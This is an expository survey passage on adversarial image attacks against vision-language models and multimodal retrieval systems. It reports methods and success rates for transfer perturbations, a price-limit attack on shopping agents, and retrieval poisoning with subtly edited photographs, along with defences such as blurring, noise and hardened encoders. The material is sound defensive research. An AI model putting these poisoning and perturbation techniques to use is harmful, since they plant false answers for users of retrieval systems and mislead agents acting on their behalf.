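Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined why earlier attacks of this kind had mostly failed on commercial models. The failed perturbations were spread almost evenly over the picture and had no recognizable detail. The models described some of these images vaguely, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". For three earlier attacks, such descriptions made up 6% to 21% of failures on GPT-4o, 11% to 29% on Claude 3.5 and 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0. In a retrieval system, a failed perturbation could therefore still prevent the user from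 getting an answer.

Their own method, M-Attack, uses three CLIP surrogates much like LUCID's: the small ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 and the much larger ViT-g/14. Its objective is

maximize the average over m of cos( fₘ(c(x + δ)), fₘ(t) )

Here fₘ is the image encoder of surrogate m, x the photograph, δ the perturbation and t the target image. The function c crops a random part covering at least half of the photograph and enlarges it to full size. Because the crop changes at every step, many different parts of the photograph have to resemble the target. Matching the whole photograph to the whole target gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models. As with Collisio, progress on the surrogate poorly predicted success on other models.

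Li and colleagues report success rates above 90% for M-Attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Success rates varied far more on other companies' models. Jia and colleagues built on M-Attack to create FOA-Attack, which later supplied LUCID's objective. They tested both attacks on five closed models, using a lenient definition of success. Success rates ranged from 17.9% to 89.1% for M-Attack and from 28.4% to 95.6% for FOA-Attack.

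FRA-Attack, which Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, keeps the three surrogates, the random crops and the optimal transport of FOA-Attack. It adds two filters. One acts on the vectors of the image patches and keeps the components that change quickly from patch to patch, since the whole-picture vector already covers what the patches share. The other acts on the pixel gradient and weakens its fine-grained components, where Yuan and colleagues expect most of the surrogate's peculiarities to lie. It multiplies each component by

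(1 − d)^1.5

where d runs from 0 for the slowest variation across the picture to 1 for the fastest. A component halfway along this scale keeps about 35% of its strength.

Yuan and colleagues chose the exponent 1.5 by trying several values on six models, five of which also appear in their main test. The average success rate on those six was 69.0% with an exponent of 1.5, 60.5% with 0.5, 57.0% with 2.5, and 62.8% without the filter. An attacker who cannot query the deployed model could therefore pick a value that makes the attack worse than using no filter. Still, FRA-Attack outperformed its strongest competitor, M-Attack-V2, on models that were not used to choose the exponent. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, FRA-Attack succeeded 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.9% for M-Attack-V2.

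### Results on fifteen models

The test uses 1,000 pairs of a photograph and an unrelated target image, with a budget of 16/255. The model under attack describes the perturbed photograph and, separately, the target image. GPT-4o then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A pair counts as a success if the rating is above 0.5, but Yuan and colleagues also report other thresholds. These are the success rates of FRA-Attack in per cent:

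| Model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 75.4 | 44.5 | 26.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 72.3 | 46.9 | 33.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | 84.4 | 50.8 | 32.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 92.9 | 67.4 | 45.5 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 92.1 | 72.9 | 57.3 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 94.2 | 76.8 | 58.5 | 12.1 |
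| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 77.3 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B (open) | 82.2 | 57.3 | 38.0 | 4.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 90.4 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 94.8 | 77.6 | 60.1 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 95.6 | 80.6 | 67.0 | 18.3 |
| GLM-4.6V (open) | 97.4 | 87.1 | 74.9 | 17.1 |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the closed models' rates range from 44.5% to 76.8%. The sampling error with 1,000 pairs is about 1.6 points, and repeated runs of the attack differ by two or three points, so the gaps between companies are real. Three of the open models have higher rates than any closed one, but Gemma 3, also an open model, has the lowest rate of all.

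The remaining three models are versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash that reason before they answer. Their rates at 0.5 are 46.1%, 74.0% and 51.0%, each within three points of the ordinary version's rate. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the perturbation corrupts the visual input before any reasoning starts. But a model asked to describe a picture has little to reason about, so a question that comes with other evidence contradicting the picture would test this conclusion better.

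DeBias-Attack's captioning test lacked a success rate for unperturbed photographs. FRA-Attack's test has an approximate substitute, because Yuan and colleagues also ran four older attacks on 100 of the pairs. On every model in the table except Gemma 3, these attacks succeeded for 0% to 2% of pairs at the 0.5 threshold. Descriptions of unrelated pictures therefore rarely pass the threshold by accident, and nearly all of FRA-Attack's success on those models comes from its perturbation. On Gemma 3, the older attacks succeeded for 9% to 16% of pairs, and 4% to 10% of pairs scored above 0.9. Attacks that fail on the other models are unlikely to have reproduced the target so exactly. Gemma may sometimes have given nearly the same reply to both pictures, in which case part of FRA-Attack's 28% success rate on Gemma is unrelated to the attack.

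In 2025, OpenAI's model was more vulnerable than Anthropic's to FOA-Attack, but a test on newer models found the reverse. Jia and colleagues' 2025 attack succeeded for 81% of images on GPT-4o and 16% on Claude 3.5. Using the same evaluation method, Yuan and colleagues found that it succeeded for 27.3% on GPT-5.4 and 51.3% on Claude Opus 4.6. The cause is unknown because neither company publishes the design of its image encoder. An operator who chose a generator for its resistance in 2025 could not have counted on its successor to be as resistant.

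Tests also have to be repeated on new models for the same reason. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* extended them in August 2026 to five newer commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Among the open models in its main comparison, its attack improved most over M-Attack-V2 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, succeeding for 82.1% of pairs compared with 70.5%.

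### From a matching description to a false answer

The judge prompt instructs GPT-4o to ignore fine-grained details and to reserve scores from 0.5 to 0.7 for descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave things out. A success in the table therefore means, roughly, that the tested model named the target's main subject.

Someone who poisons a retrieval system usually needs the model to get a particular detail wrong. For the rooster question, the target would be a picture of a rooster with an extra toe, and the perturbed photograph might show an ordinary rooster. A model would probably describe both as a rooster in a farmyard, so the judge would rate the descriptions as nearly identical whether or not the model had miscounted the toes in the perturbed one.

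Stricter measures give much lower rates. GPT-4o extracted up to three nouns from each description of a target, and Yuan and colleagues checked how often the description of the perturbed photograph contained all of them. It did for 20% of 100 pairs on GPT-5.4, 21% on Gemini 3 Flash and 28% on Claude Opus 4.6. The similarity between the two descriptions exceeded 0.9 for 3% to 12% of pairs on the closed models. That threshold may be too strict, because two descriptions of the same picture by the same model might not always reach it. Comparing a second description of each target with the first would have shown how high the score can go.

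The captioning test is harder than poisoning in one respect. Its photograph and target have nothing in common, so the perturbation has to override a whole scene, whereas a poisoned photograph that is already on topic needs only one detail changed. The captioning rates therefore can't be treated as either an overestimate or an underestimate of the rate of false answers. Yuan and colleagues leave question answering to future work. They also say their method isn't designed for screenshots full of text or for line drawings, both of which are common in collections of company documents.

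Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, test something closer to a false answer. A shopping agent sees a screenshot with one expensive item and one cheap item and has to obey a price limit, for example by buying the cheapest. The attacker, a merchant, perturbs only the photograph of the expensive item, within a budget of 8/255, and leaves the prices readable. The optimization pushes two open models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6, towards clicking on that item and moves the photograph's vector towards the average of 500 cheap products. The attacker must also know the layout of the screen. These are the percentages of 200 scenarios in which a closed model chose the expensive item:

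| Photograph of the expensive item | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| With a visible "Best Deal" label | 19 | 15 | 13 |
| Perturbed using Qwen-VL alone | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Perturbed using Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 | 41 | 39 | 35 |

The perturbation clearly transfers, since the unperturbed rate is 2%. But with two items on the screen, a model that the perturbation merely confused could choose the expensive one up to half the time, so a rate of 41% doesn't prove that the model saw a cheap-looking product. The captioning test is more convincing here because a confused model would hardly ever name the right target by luck.

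Other tests by Qian and Kang suggest that clear text limits the effect of pixel changes. Against Mobile-Agent-v2, an open agent that runs on Qwen-VL, the attack succeeded in 82% of scenarios when the agent had only the screenshot. The rate fell to 52% when the agent also received the page's underlying structure, which lists the prices as text, and to 13% when it had only that structure. Pixel changes presumably cannot affect an agent that sees no picture, so some of the 13% must have another cause. In separate trials, the user's wording also affected the success rate, which was about 95% when the user vaguely asked for the best deal and about 68% when the user set a limit of $50. Genuine text next to a perturbed image may also help protect a generator, although the experiments with planted descriptions found that closed generators follow false text too.

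*ADVEDM* (2025), an attack on vision-language models that control robots and cars, comes even closer to changing one detail. It removes or adds a single object in what the model perceives and tries to leave the rest of the scene intact. The ordinary version assumes that the attacker has the victim's image-text encoder. On five open models with a perturbation budget of 8/255, removal succeeded for 76.8% of images on average and addition for 70.2%.

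For commercial models, the attack uses three versions of CLIP and one SigLIP model as surrogate encoders. Removal succeeded for 58% of 100 images on GPT-4o, 55% on Gemini 2.0 and 60% on Claude 3.5, an average drop of about 19 points. Addition dropped by roughly 30 points, to about 40%. These tests also used a larger perturbation budget, 16/255, so the drops would have been greater at equal budgets. Addition dropped more than removal, which fits the pattern in image retrieval, where breaking a match was easier than promoting a chosen image.

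The removal rates overstate the attack's targeted effect, because a model may also leave an object out of its description for ordinary reasons or because the perturbation damaged the picture as a whole. In the commercial tests, only 70% of the objects in the original descriptions were still described after the removal attack, so any given object had about a 30% chance of disappearing, compared with 58% for the targeted object. By that estimate, the targeted effect on commercial models is about half the 58% removal rate.

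### The number of surrogates and the pixel budget

Qian and Kang measured success on GPT-4o with different numbers of surrogates. It was 13% with Qwen-VL alone, 16% with LLaVA-1.6 alone, and 41% with both. Adding MiniGPT-4 raised it to 43%, and adding InternVL as well raised it to 45%. Qian and Kang call the figures descriptive, not statistical estimates. With 200 scenarios, the increase from one surrogate to two is far larger than chance would produce, but the gain from 41% to 45% is eight scenarios and could easily be due to chance.

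On the agent that runs on Qwen-VL, images built with Qwen-VL alone succeeded 76% of the time, and adding LLaVA-1.6 as a second surrogate raised this only to 82%. On GPT-4o, the second surrogate raised the success rate by 28 points. An attacker who tested the images only on Qwen-VL would therefore see little reason to use an ensemble.

Yuan and colleagues found an even greater dependence on the ensemble. Here FRA-Attack runs with one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, and with all three, apparently on the same 100 pairs:

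| Surrogates | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 alone | 6 | 23 | 14 |
| Three CLIP models | 43 | 82 | 55 |

With ViT-B/16 alone, M-Attack did not exceed 2% on any of the three. However, ViT-B/16 is small, and the ensemble includes the much larger ViT-g/14, which Yuan and colleagues did not test alone. Part of the gain may therefore come from having one strong surrogate rather than several. This objection applies less to the GPT-4o comparison because both models in the two-model ensemble did poorly alone.

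The simplified calculation used for *Medusa* also predicts that each extra surrogate helps less than the one before, with the second raising the cosine with an unseen model's gradient by only about 0.06. The measured jump at two surrogates is much steeper, possibly because a small improvement in direction can turn many failed images into successful ones at once.

Adding surrogates had the opposite effect on Shereen and colleagues' universal document page, which performed worse on CLIP-L as they added retrievers. That page had to match every question on encoders that arrange questions and pages very differently. In the captioning attacks, each image has one target, and all three surrogates are versions of CLIP that can recognize what the target shows, so their demands on the pixels conflict much less.

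Those attacks also use a larger perturbation budget. On GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the captioning attack FRA-Attack succeeded on an average of 4.0% of pairs at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. The document page, also perturbed at 8/255, had no visible effect on a new generator.

### Encoders unlike the surrogates

Qian and Kang also tested the attack on other image encoders, in a probe they call preliminary and regard as indicative only. The attack succeeded in 82% of cases on CLIP-L, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. EVA-CLIP is a relative of CLIP, so the order suggests that success falls as encoders become less similar to CLIP. But 82% is also the rate on the open agent whose model the attacker used as a surrogate. The drop to 52% may therefore mostly reflect the loss of access to the model, and only the differences of 6 to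 13 points among the other three would reflect the type of encoder.

The open models in the FRA-Attack test do not follow this order. Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL both use image encoders from the SigLIP family, yet the success rate is 28.0% on Gemma and about 80% on the two Qwen models. Transfer may depend as much on how the developer trained the rest of the system, and how the system resizes and divides the image, as on the encoder's family.

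A developer can also harden an encoder by adversarial training on perturbed images, the method behind the FARE models that Lazzaro and colleagues tested as retrievers. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, put ordinary and hardened encoders into the same model, LLaVA, and attacked each version with full access to its weights. The perturbations, within 8/255, aim to make the output wrong in any way. The table gives averages for captioning, scored by agreement with human captions (CIDEr, where higher is better), and for the percentage of questions answered correctly:

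| Image encoder | Captions, unperturbed | Captions, attacked | Questions, unperturbed | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

FARE is a fine-tuned CLIP whose vectors stay close to the originals so that it can replace CLIP without further changes. AdvXLCLIP-L was instead trained adversarially throughout its training on image-text pairs from the web, and Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA around it. The resulting model resists perturbed images much better and loses little on unperturbed ones.

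Malik and colleagues compute these attacks on the model under test, so their results do not measure transfer from an ordinary encoder to a hardened one. But the results give a rough upper limit on transfer, because a perturbation built on another model normally does less damage than one built on the model itself. Attacks aiming for a specific caption succeeded close to 100% of the time on ordinary CLIP. With perturbations of up to 8/255, they also largely succeeded on FARE, but their success rate on AdvXLCLIP-L stayed low.

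Qian and Kang replaced the agent's encoder with Robust-CLIP, another hardened CLIP, and the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 58%. With AdPO, a newer hardening method, it fell to 53%. When they reused images built for the ordinary encoder, more than half of the attacks also worked on a hardened one. They argue that this is because the attack moves a photograph's vector towards those of real cheap products, whereas hardening mainly prevents large, arbitrary shifts. Checking the price separately before each purchase worked better, cutting the success rate to 12%, but the agent's accuracy without an attack dropped from 96% to 88%.

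### Blurring and noise before the generator

The rates for commercial models already reflect any resizing or compression that providers apply to uploaded images. An operator can also process retrieved images before passing them to the model, and Yuan and colleagues tested three ways of doing so on 100 pairs. The rates for unprocessed images come from another of their runs on 100 pairs.

| Processing | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
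|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 82 | 55 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 48 | 80 | 55 |
| Cropping to the central 90%, then enlarging | 59 | 83 | 63 |
| Slight blur | 3 | 29 | 22 |

JPEG compression was not an effective defence. Yuan and colleagues credit FRA-Attack's resistance to its gradient filter, which favours coarse patterns that compression preserves. But M-Attack-V2, which lacks the filter, was also nearly as successful after compression as in the main test. Cropping seems to have helped the attacker, perhaps because the images had been optimized for random crops.

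A mild blur, in which each pixel kept about 62% of its own value and took the rest from its neighbours, almost eliminated FRA-Attack's success on GPT-5.4. This result fits poorly with the idea that the attack relies on coarse patterns. It also differs from Qian and Kang's white-box test, in which a stronger blur only lowered success from 82% to 68%. A perturbation that barely works on an unfamiliar model may be easier to disrupt than one built for that model. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how blurring affects descriptions of ordinary photographs. On scanned pages with small print, blurring could make the genuine evidence harder to read.

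Malik and colleagues found that random noise is also an effective defence. They added it to each image just before passing the image to LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder. Performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the hardened models, with little loss on unperturbed images. The noise moved the vectors of perturbed images back towards those of the originals, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. It shifted the vectors of unperturbed images much less, which suggests that perturbations, unlike ordinary image content, depend on a fragile arrangement of pixels.

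The benefit persisted when the attacker knew about the noise and optimized the image over many noisy copies, but not when an attacker with full access adapted the attack to the whole defence. Someone who plants an image for an unknown closed generator has much less information than either attacker, so noise or a slight blur may work better against a transferred perturbation than against the attacks in this test.

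## Edited images that need no model-specific perturbation

Blurring, added noise and hardened encoders all defend against a faint pixel pattern. A picture that openly shows the false answer has no such pattern and does not depend on one model's weights. GPT-4o's picture in the document experiment and the drawn scenes of Ha and colleagues are examples. Liang and colleagues instead start from a genuine photograph that answers the question and change one visible detail so that it supports a false answer. The attacker writes no caption and has no access to the system's models.

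### One changed detail

The questions come from *WebQA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2021), a public benchmark whose annotators wrote questions that require looking at a picture and that a text search would not easily answer. One asks what Rembrandt is holding in his self-portrait as Saint Paul. The painting shows a book, and the edited version shows a sword. Another asks for the colour of the downspouts on a pub in Chester, which the edit changes from red to black.

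Liang and colleagues produced the edits automatically with open models. Gemma 4 31B chose a wrong answer and an edit that would make it look right, an image-editing model made the edit, and Gemma checked whether the new image clearly supported the wrong answer. Gemma is not among the retrievers, captioning models or generators they attacked.

Such an image should work on unfamiliar retrievers because it needs so little from them. A perturbation has to move an image's vector a long way on a model the attacker has never seen. An edit only has to leave the vector roughly where it was, since the genuine photograph already matches the question. If q, x and x′ are the vectors of the question, the genuine photograph and the edited one, all of length 1, then

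|q · x′ − q · x| ≤ ‖x′ − x‖

An encoder that barely registers the edit will therefore give both photographs nearly the same score, whatever the question.

Common encoders seem to overlook details. *h-Edit* (2025), a study of image-editing methods, proposes that even an accurate edit raises CLIP similarity only slightly when the edited attribute is a small part of the text. In *Visual-RAG*, Wu, Long and colleagues (2025) had a large CLIP model rank 200 to 300 photographs of a single species for each question about one feature, such as the colour of a flower's stamens. The top-ranked photograph showed the feature for only 26% of the questions.

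Liang and colleagues measured how far their edits moved the vectors, using 180 pairs of genuine and edited photographs. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) was below 0.2 for 98.9% of the pairs when the retriever encoded the pictures themselves, and for 88.3% when it encoded captions of the pictures. The retrieval rates are better evidence, because a distance of 0.2 still allows the score to change by up to 0.63, and a few hundredths can decide which image ranks first.

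The generator, unlike the retriever, has to detect the detail. The user's question helps by directing the model to the relevant part of the picture. In one example, Liang and colleagues plotted which parts of a rooster photograph Qwen3-VL-4B attended to. Its attention spread over the whole picture when it was asked for a caption, but concentrated on the feet when it was asked about toes.

### Searching by caption and searching by image

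Liang and colleagues attack two kinds of system with the same edited photographs. In the caption pipeline, a vision-language model writes a caption for each photograph, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large compares the question with the captions. In the shared-space pipeline, one embedding model encodes both the question and the photographs. Both pipelines pass only the top-ranked photograph to the generator, without its caption.

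The test uses 1,260 edited photographs, 140 for each of nine types of edit. The collections hold 1,000, 10,000 or 30,000 ordinary photographs from COCO or Flickr30k. These are the percentages of questions for which the edited photograph ranked first in the shared-space pipeline:

| Retriever | COCO, 1,000 | COCO, 10,000 | COCO, 30,000 | Flickr30k, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 88.65 | 74.60 | 66.75 | 70.87 |
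| SigLIP | 92.62 | 82.14 | 76.75 | 75.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 94.60 | 88.57 | 84.05 | 87.70 |

The newest retriever, which Alibaba's Qwen team described in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), returns the planted image most often. Shereen and colleagues found the reverse for their universal perturbed page, which ranked first for every test question on CLIP-L and for none on the two newer retrievers. The difference makes sense if retrievers find an edited photograph the same way they find any other, since a retriever that is better at finding pictures of a particular pub is then also better at finding a doctored picture of that pub. An operator who upgrades the retriever therefore gains accuracy but also becomes more exposed to this attack.

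Three models are a small sample, though, and they differ in size as well as age. Liang and colleagues also don't report how often each retriever returns the genuine photograph from the same collection. That rate is probably close to the edited image's, but without this control we can't tell whether the edit makes the image less likely to be retrieved.

In the caption pipeline, how often the edited image ranks first depends on which model writes the captions. With 30,000 COCO photographs, it ranked first for 79.8% of questions when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the captions, 72.0% with GPT-5.4 and 57.2% with Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of nine captioning models. On Flickr30k, the rates ranged from 67.0% to 88.0%. Better captions presumably identify the subject more precisely, which again helps both attackers and honest users.

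### End-to-end success

The table gives end-to-end success rates, in per cent, with 30,000 photographs. Each cell shows the lowest and highest rate across the captioning models or, in the shared-space pipeline, across the three retrievers.

| Generator | COCO, captions | COCO, shared space | Flickr30k, captions | Flickr30k, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.71–55.87 | 46.35–58.97 | 47.78–61.98 | 49.60–61.27 |
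| GPT-5.4 | 40.95–56.67 | 47.22–58.49 | 47.94–62.62 | 49.60–60.71 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 40.16–55.71 | 46.27–57.94 | 47.06–62.06 | 48.81–60.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.56–55.32 | 46.27–57.14 | 47.46–61.19 | 48.25–60.24 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 42.94–58.89 | 48.97–61.19 | 50.63–65.40 | 51.67–63.89 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.56–55.08 | 45.63–57.38 | 47.70–60.79 | 48.10–59.84 |

The choice of generator makes little difference. Within any column, the six generators' lowest rates are within four points of one another, and their highest rates are within about four. Switching the captioning model changes the result by 13 to 16 points. Success rates on closed models varied much more for the perturbed photographs in the previous section, from 44.5% to 76.8%.

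One of these systems probably used only closed models. In the COCO caption pipeline, the attack succeeded on up to 55.87% of questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is close to the product of the 79.8% retrieval rate with Claude's own captions and the 69.5% rate at which Claude followed the edited photograph, which suggests that Claude wrote the captions, an OpenAI model searched them and Claude answered. Liang and colleagues also checked their illustrative example on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but measured rates only on the six generators in the table.

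### Overriding what the model already knows

A generator may follow a false picture simply because it can't answer the question on its own. To exclude such cases, Liang and colleagues first put each question to the generator without an image. Their override rate is the share of its correct answers that changed to the attacker's answer when the generator received the edited photograph.

| Generator | Correct, no image | Correct, genuine photograph | Attacker's answer, edited photograph | Override rate |
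|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.1 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 70.1 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.9 | 87.1 | 69.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.3 | 75.6 | 68.7 | 59.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0 | 86.1 | 73.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.0 | 82.9 | 68.1 | 62.4 |

Knowing the answer gives the generators limited protection. The columns together imply that they gave the attacker's answer to about 62% of the questions they could answer alone and 75% to 80% of those they could not.

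As a control for the edit, Claude was also shown the genuine photograph. It then answered 86.0% of questions correctly, so at most 14% of its answers could have matched the attacker's by accident. The edit therefore accounts for at least 55 of the 69.5 percentage points. The same subtraction gives at least 53 points for GPT-5.4 and 44 for Llama 4 Maverick.

The override rate is imperfect because a model can guess the correct answer without an image. In WebQA's test set, 55% of the image questions are yes/no or multiple-choice. Liang and colleagues call a question easy if two open models both answered it correctly without an image, and hard if both failed. The override rate averaged 60.6% on easy questions and 69.1% on hard ones, where more of the correct answers are probably guesses. The figure for easy questions is therefore the better estimate of how often an image overrides an answer the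 model actually knew.

On hard questions, the generators followed the edited photograph about as often as the genuine one. They gave the right answer 73.7% of the time with the genuine photograph and the attacker's answer 76.4% of the time with the edited one. On easy questions, the figures were 93.4% and 63.3%.

The prompt may raise all these rates, since it tells the generator to answer "based on the retrieved image". But other research suggests models tend to follow the picture even without such an instruction. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) showed three open models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked about the usual case, for example "What color are most strawberries?" Qwen2-VL answered 87.1% of the colour questions correctly with an ordinary picture and 47.5% with a recoloured one. When the pictures reversed the relative sizes of two objects,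 its accuracy on size questions fell from 96.6% to 23.2%. The other two models had similar losses.

Golovanevsky and colleagues also read out LLaVA-Next's provisional answer at each layer. With a recoloured picture, the probability of the remembered answer rose in the middle and later layers, and the picture's answer overtook it only in the last ones. The model gave the picture's answer even though it had the correct fact available.

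The phrasing of the question can shift this balance. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the same recoloured pictures and analyses only cases where a model gives the picture's colour when asked about the object "here" and the true colour when asked about the object "usually". An operator might therefore reduce override by prompting the generator to compare the picture with what it knows. Liang and colleagues did not test such a prompt.

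### Which details are easiest to falsify

Success depended heavily on the kind of edit. Averaged over the six generators, colour changes misled the model in 86.9% of cases and object replacements in 83.0%. The rates were 78.6% for altered signs, 76.3% for surfaces and 74.0% for people, and between 54% and 59% for shapes, scenes, counts and layouts. The claim that the attack uses no text needs qualification, since the sign edits change words or numbers already in the photograph.

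The rooster edit changes the number of toes, so it belongs to the weaker group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 54.3% of the count edits and GPT-5.4 followed 56.4%. Liang and colleagues suggest that such edits demand more precise numerical or spatial reasoning. Models may also report the usual number without counting. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests this idea by adding a leg to pictures of 91 familiar animals and asking models to count the legs. If so, a generator would resist a false count for a rooster better than for an unfamiliar object, and its resistance would be little evidence of how well it sees.

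Drawing the same number of photographs from each edit type slightly understates the attack's success. Colour edits make up 23.5% of all the images Liang and colleagues built, and layout edits only 4.0%. Weighting the nine rates by each type's share raises the average generation success from 69.8% to about 73%.

### The images that failed the check

All the rates refer to images that Gemma had accepted. Liang and colleagues began with 6,046 questions and obtained an acceptable image for 4,416 (73%). Counting the other 27% as failures lowers the end-to-end range from 40.16–65.40% to roughly 29–48%. The adjusted range is right for an attacker who must falsify one particular answer, but too low for one who can choose among questions or try again, since Liang and colleagues allowed only one attempt per image.

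In a test of 180 edited images, Gemma's check accepted 134. GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer for 73.9% of the accepted images, compared with 60.0% of all 180. By subtraction, it gave that answer for only about 9 of the 46 rejected images, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so for about 12. Gemma's check therefore predicts fairly well whether an image will mislead other models, so an attacker can use one open model to discard weak images before planting any.

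Gemma also judged whether each generator's answer matched the attacker's, so if it misread a question, the mistake could affect both which images it accepted and how it scored the answers. Liang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 or 0.90 for the answers, on 120 cases each, so the scoring looks reliable. It was 0.73 for whether an edited image supports the false answer, on 100 cases, so some of the accepted images are probably ambiguous to a human viewer.

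### Competitors in the collection

The choice of collection may matter more than any of this. Liang and colleagues describe adding the edited photographs to COCO or Flickr30k but do not mention adding the originals. Both datasets show everyday scenes, whereas WebQA's pictures show particular animals, plants, buildings and attractions. For the question about the pub in Chester, the edited photograph may have been the only picture of that pub among 30,000.

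WebQA's own collection appears much harder to search than COCO. It holds 390,000 images, and Chang and colleagues gathered an average of about 16 similar but wrong pictures for each image question. When Wu and colleagues searched the images with the question text, recall at rank 1 was 15.17%, and searching the images' captions raised it to 43.25%. Both are well below the 66.75% for CLIP on COCO, though the figures are not strictly comparable, partly because 44% of WebQA's image questions need two or more sources, which a single result cannot supply.

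If the genuine photograph were also present, its vector would be close to the edited copy's, and either could rank first. If each did so half the time, CLIP's retrieval rate on COCO would fall from 66.75% to about 33%, and the end-to-end range would fall to about 20–33%. The edited copy might rank first slightly more often, because it comes out of a generative model and *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) found that text-image retrievers tend to rank AI-generated pictures above equally relevant real ones.

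Sometimes the genuine picture is missing from the collection. An attacker can replace the image on a web page before the system crawls it, or a small collection may have no picture of an obscure subject. Liang and colleagues' set-up fits those cases well but is a poor match for a large photo archive or a shop's product catalogue.

Studies of planted text show how the design of the collection affects the result. *ToxicRAG* tests collections of 1,000 to 100,000 documents. Each collection includes the relevant documents for every target question, so the planted document always competes with them. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), the collection grows from 100,000 to 21 million passages while the number of relevant passages per question stays roughly constant. The share of questions with a planted passage in the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and the success rate for the final answers fell by 18.3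 points. The larger drop in answers may mean that genuine passages reduced the influence of planted ones even when the retriever returned both.

*Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) shows the effect of competition from genuine records in a collection fixed at 712,248 protein records. Requests worded in the records' own template matched genuine records unusually closely, and a targeted planted record reached the top 16 for 58% of them, compared with 97% of requests in free wording.

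By comparison, enlarging COCO added mostly irrelevant pictures. Going from 10,000 to 30,000 photographs lowered the rate at which the edited photograph ranked first by about 8 points on CLIP and 4.5 on Qwen3-VL-Embedding. If the rates kept falling at that pace, the edited photograph would still rank first in a collection of 300,000 for about 50% of questions on CLIP and 75% on Qwen3-VL-Embedding. A large collection alone is therefore a weak defence, and a few good pictures of the same subject could do more than hundreds of thousands of unrelated ones.

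### Filters and additional images

Liang and colleagues tested two kinds of filter on 180 edited photographs. TruFor, a program that detects image forgeries, flagged 3.89% of them. The other, a text filter that often stopped planted false descriptions, checked the photographs' automatically written captions and blocked 22.78%. It may have missed many of the others because captions often leave out the altered detail. Neither test included genuine photographs, so the false alarm rates are unknown. Liang and colleagues also did not ask people to look for the edits.

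Passing more images to the generator made the attack slightly less successful. In 180 cases where Qwen3-VL-Embedding had ranked the edited photograph first on COCO, the generators gave the attacker's answer 70.6% of the time with that photograph alone and 63.1% with the top three. The rate fell by 10.6 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the two extra photographs came from a collection that probably had no genuine picture of the subject, so they could distract the generator but seldom contradict the edit.

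Genuine photographs shown alongside the edited one might help more. Wu and colleagues gave closed models one photograph that answers the question, then added two of the same species that do not. GPT-4o's score rose from 37.7 to 43.9 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 18.6 to 45.6. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to the chance to compare the pictures. Scores also rose as the number of useful photographs among ten increased from one to five. However, all of those photographs were genuine, and a model that compares an edited picture with a real one still has to decide which to rely on.
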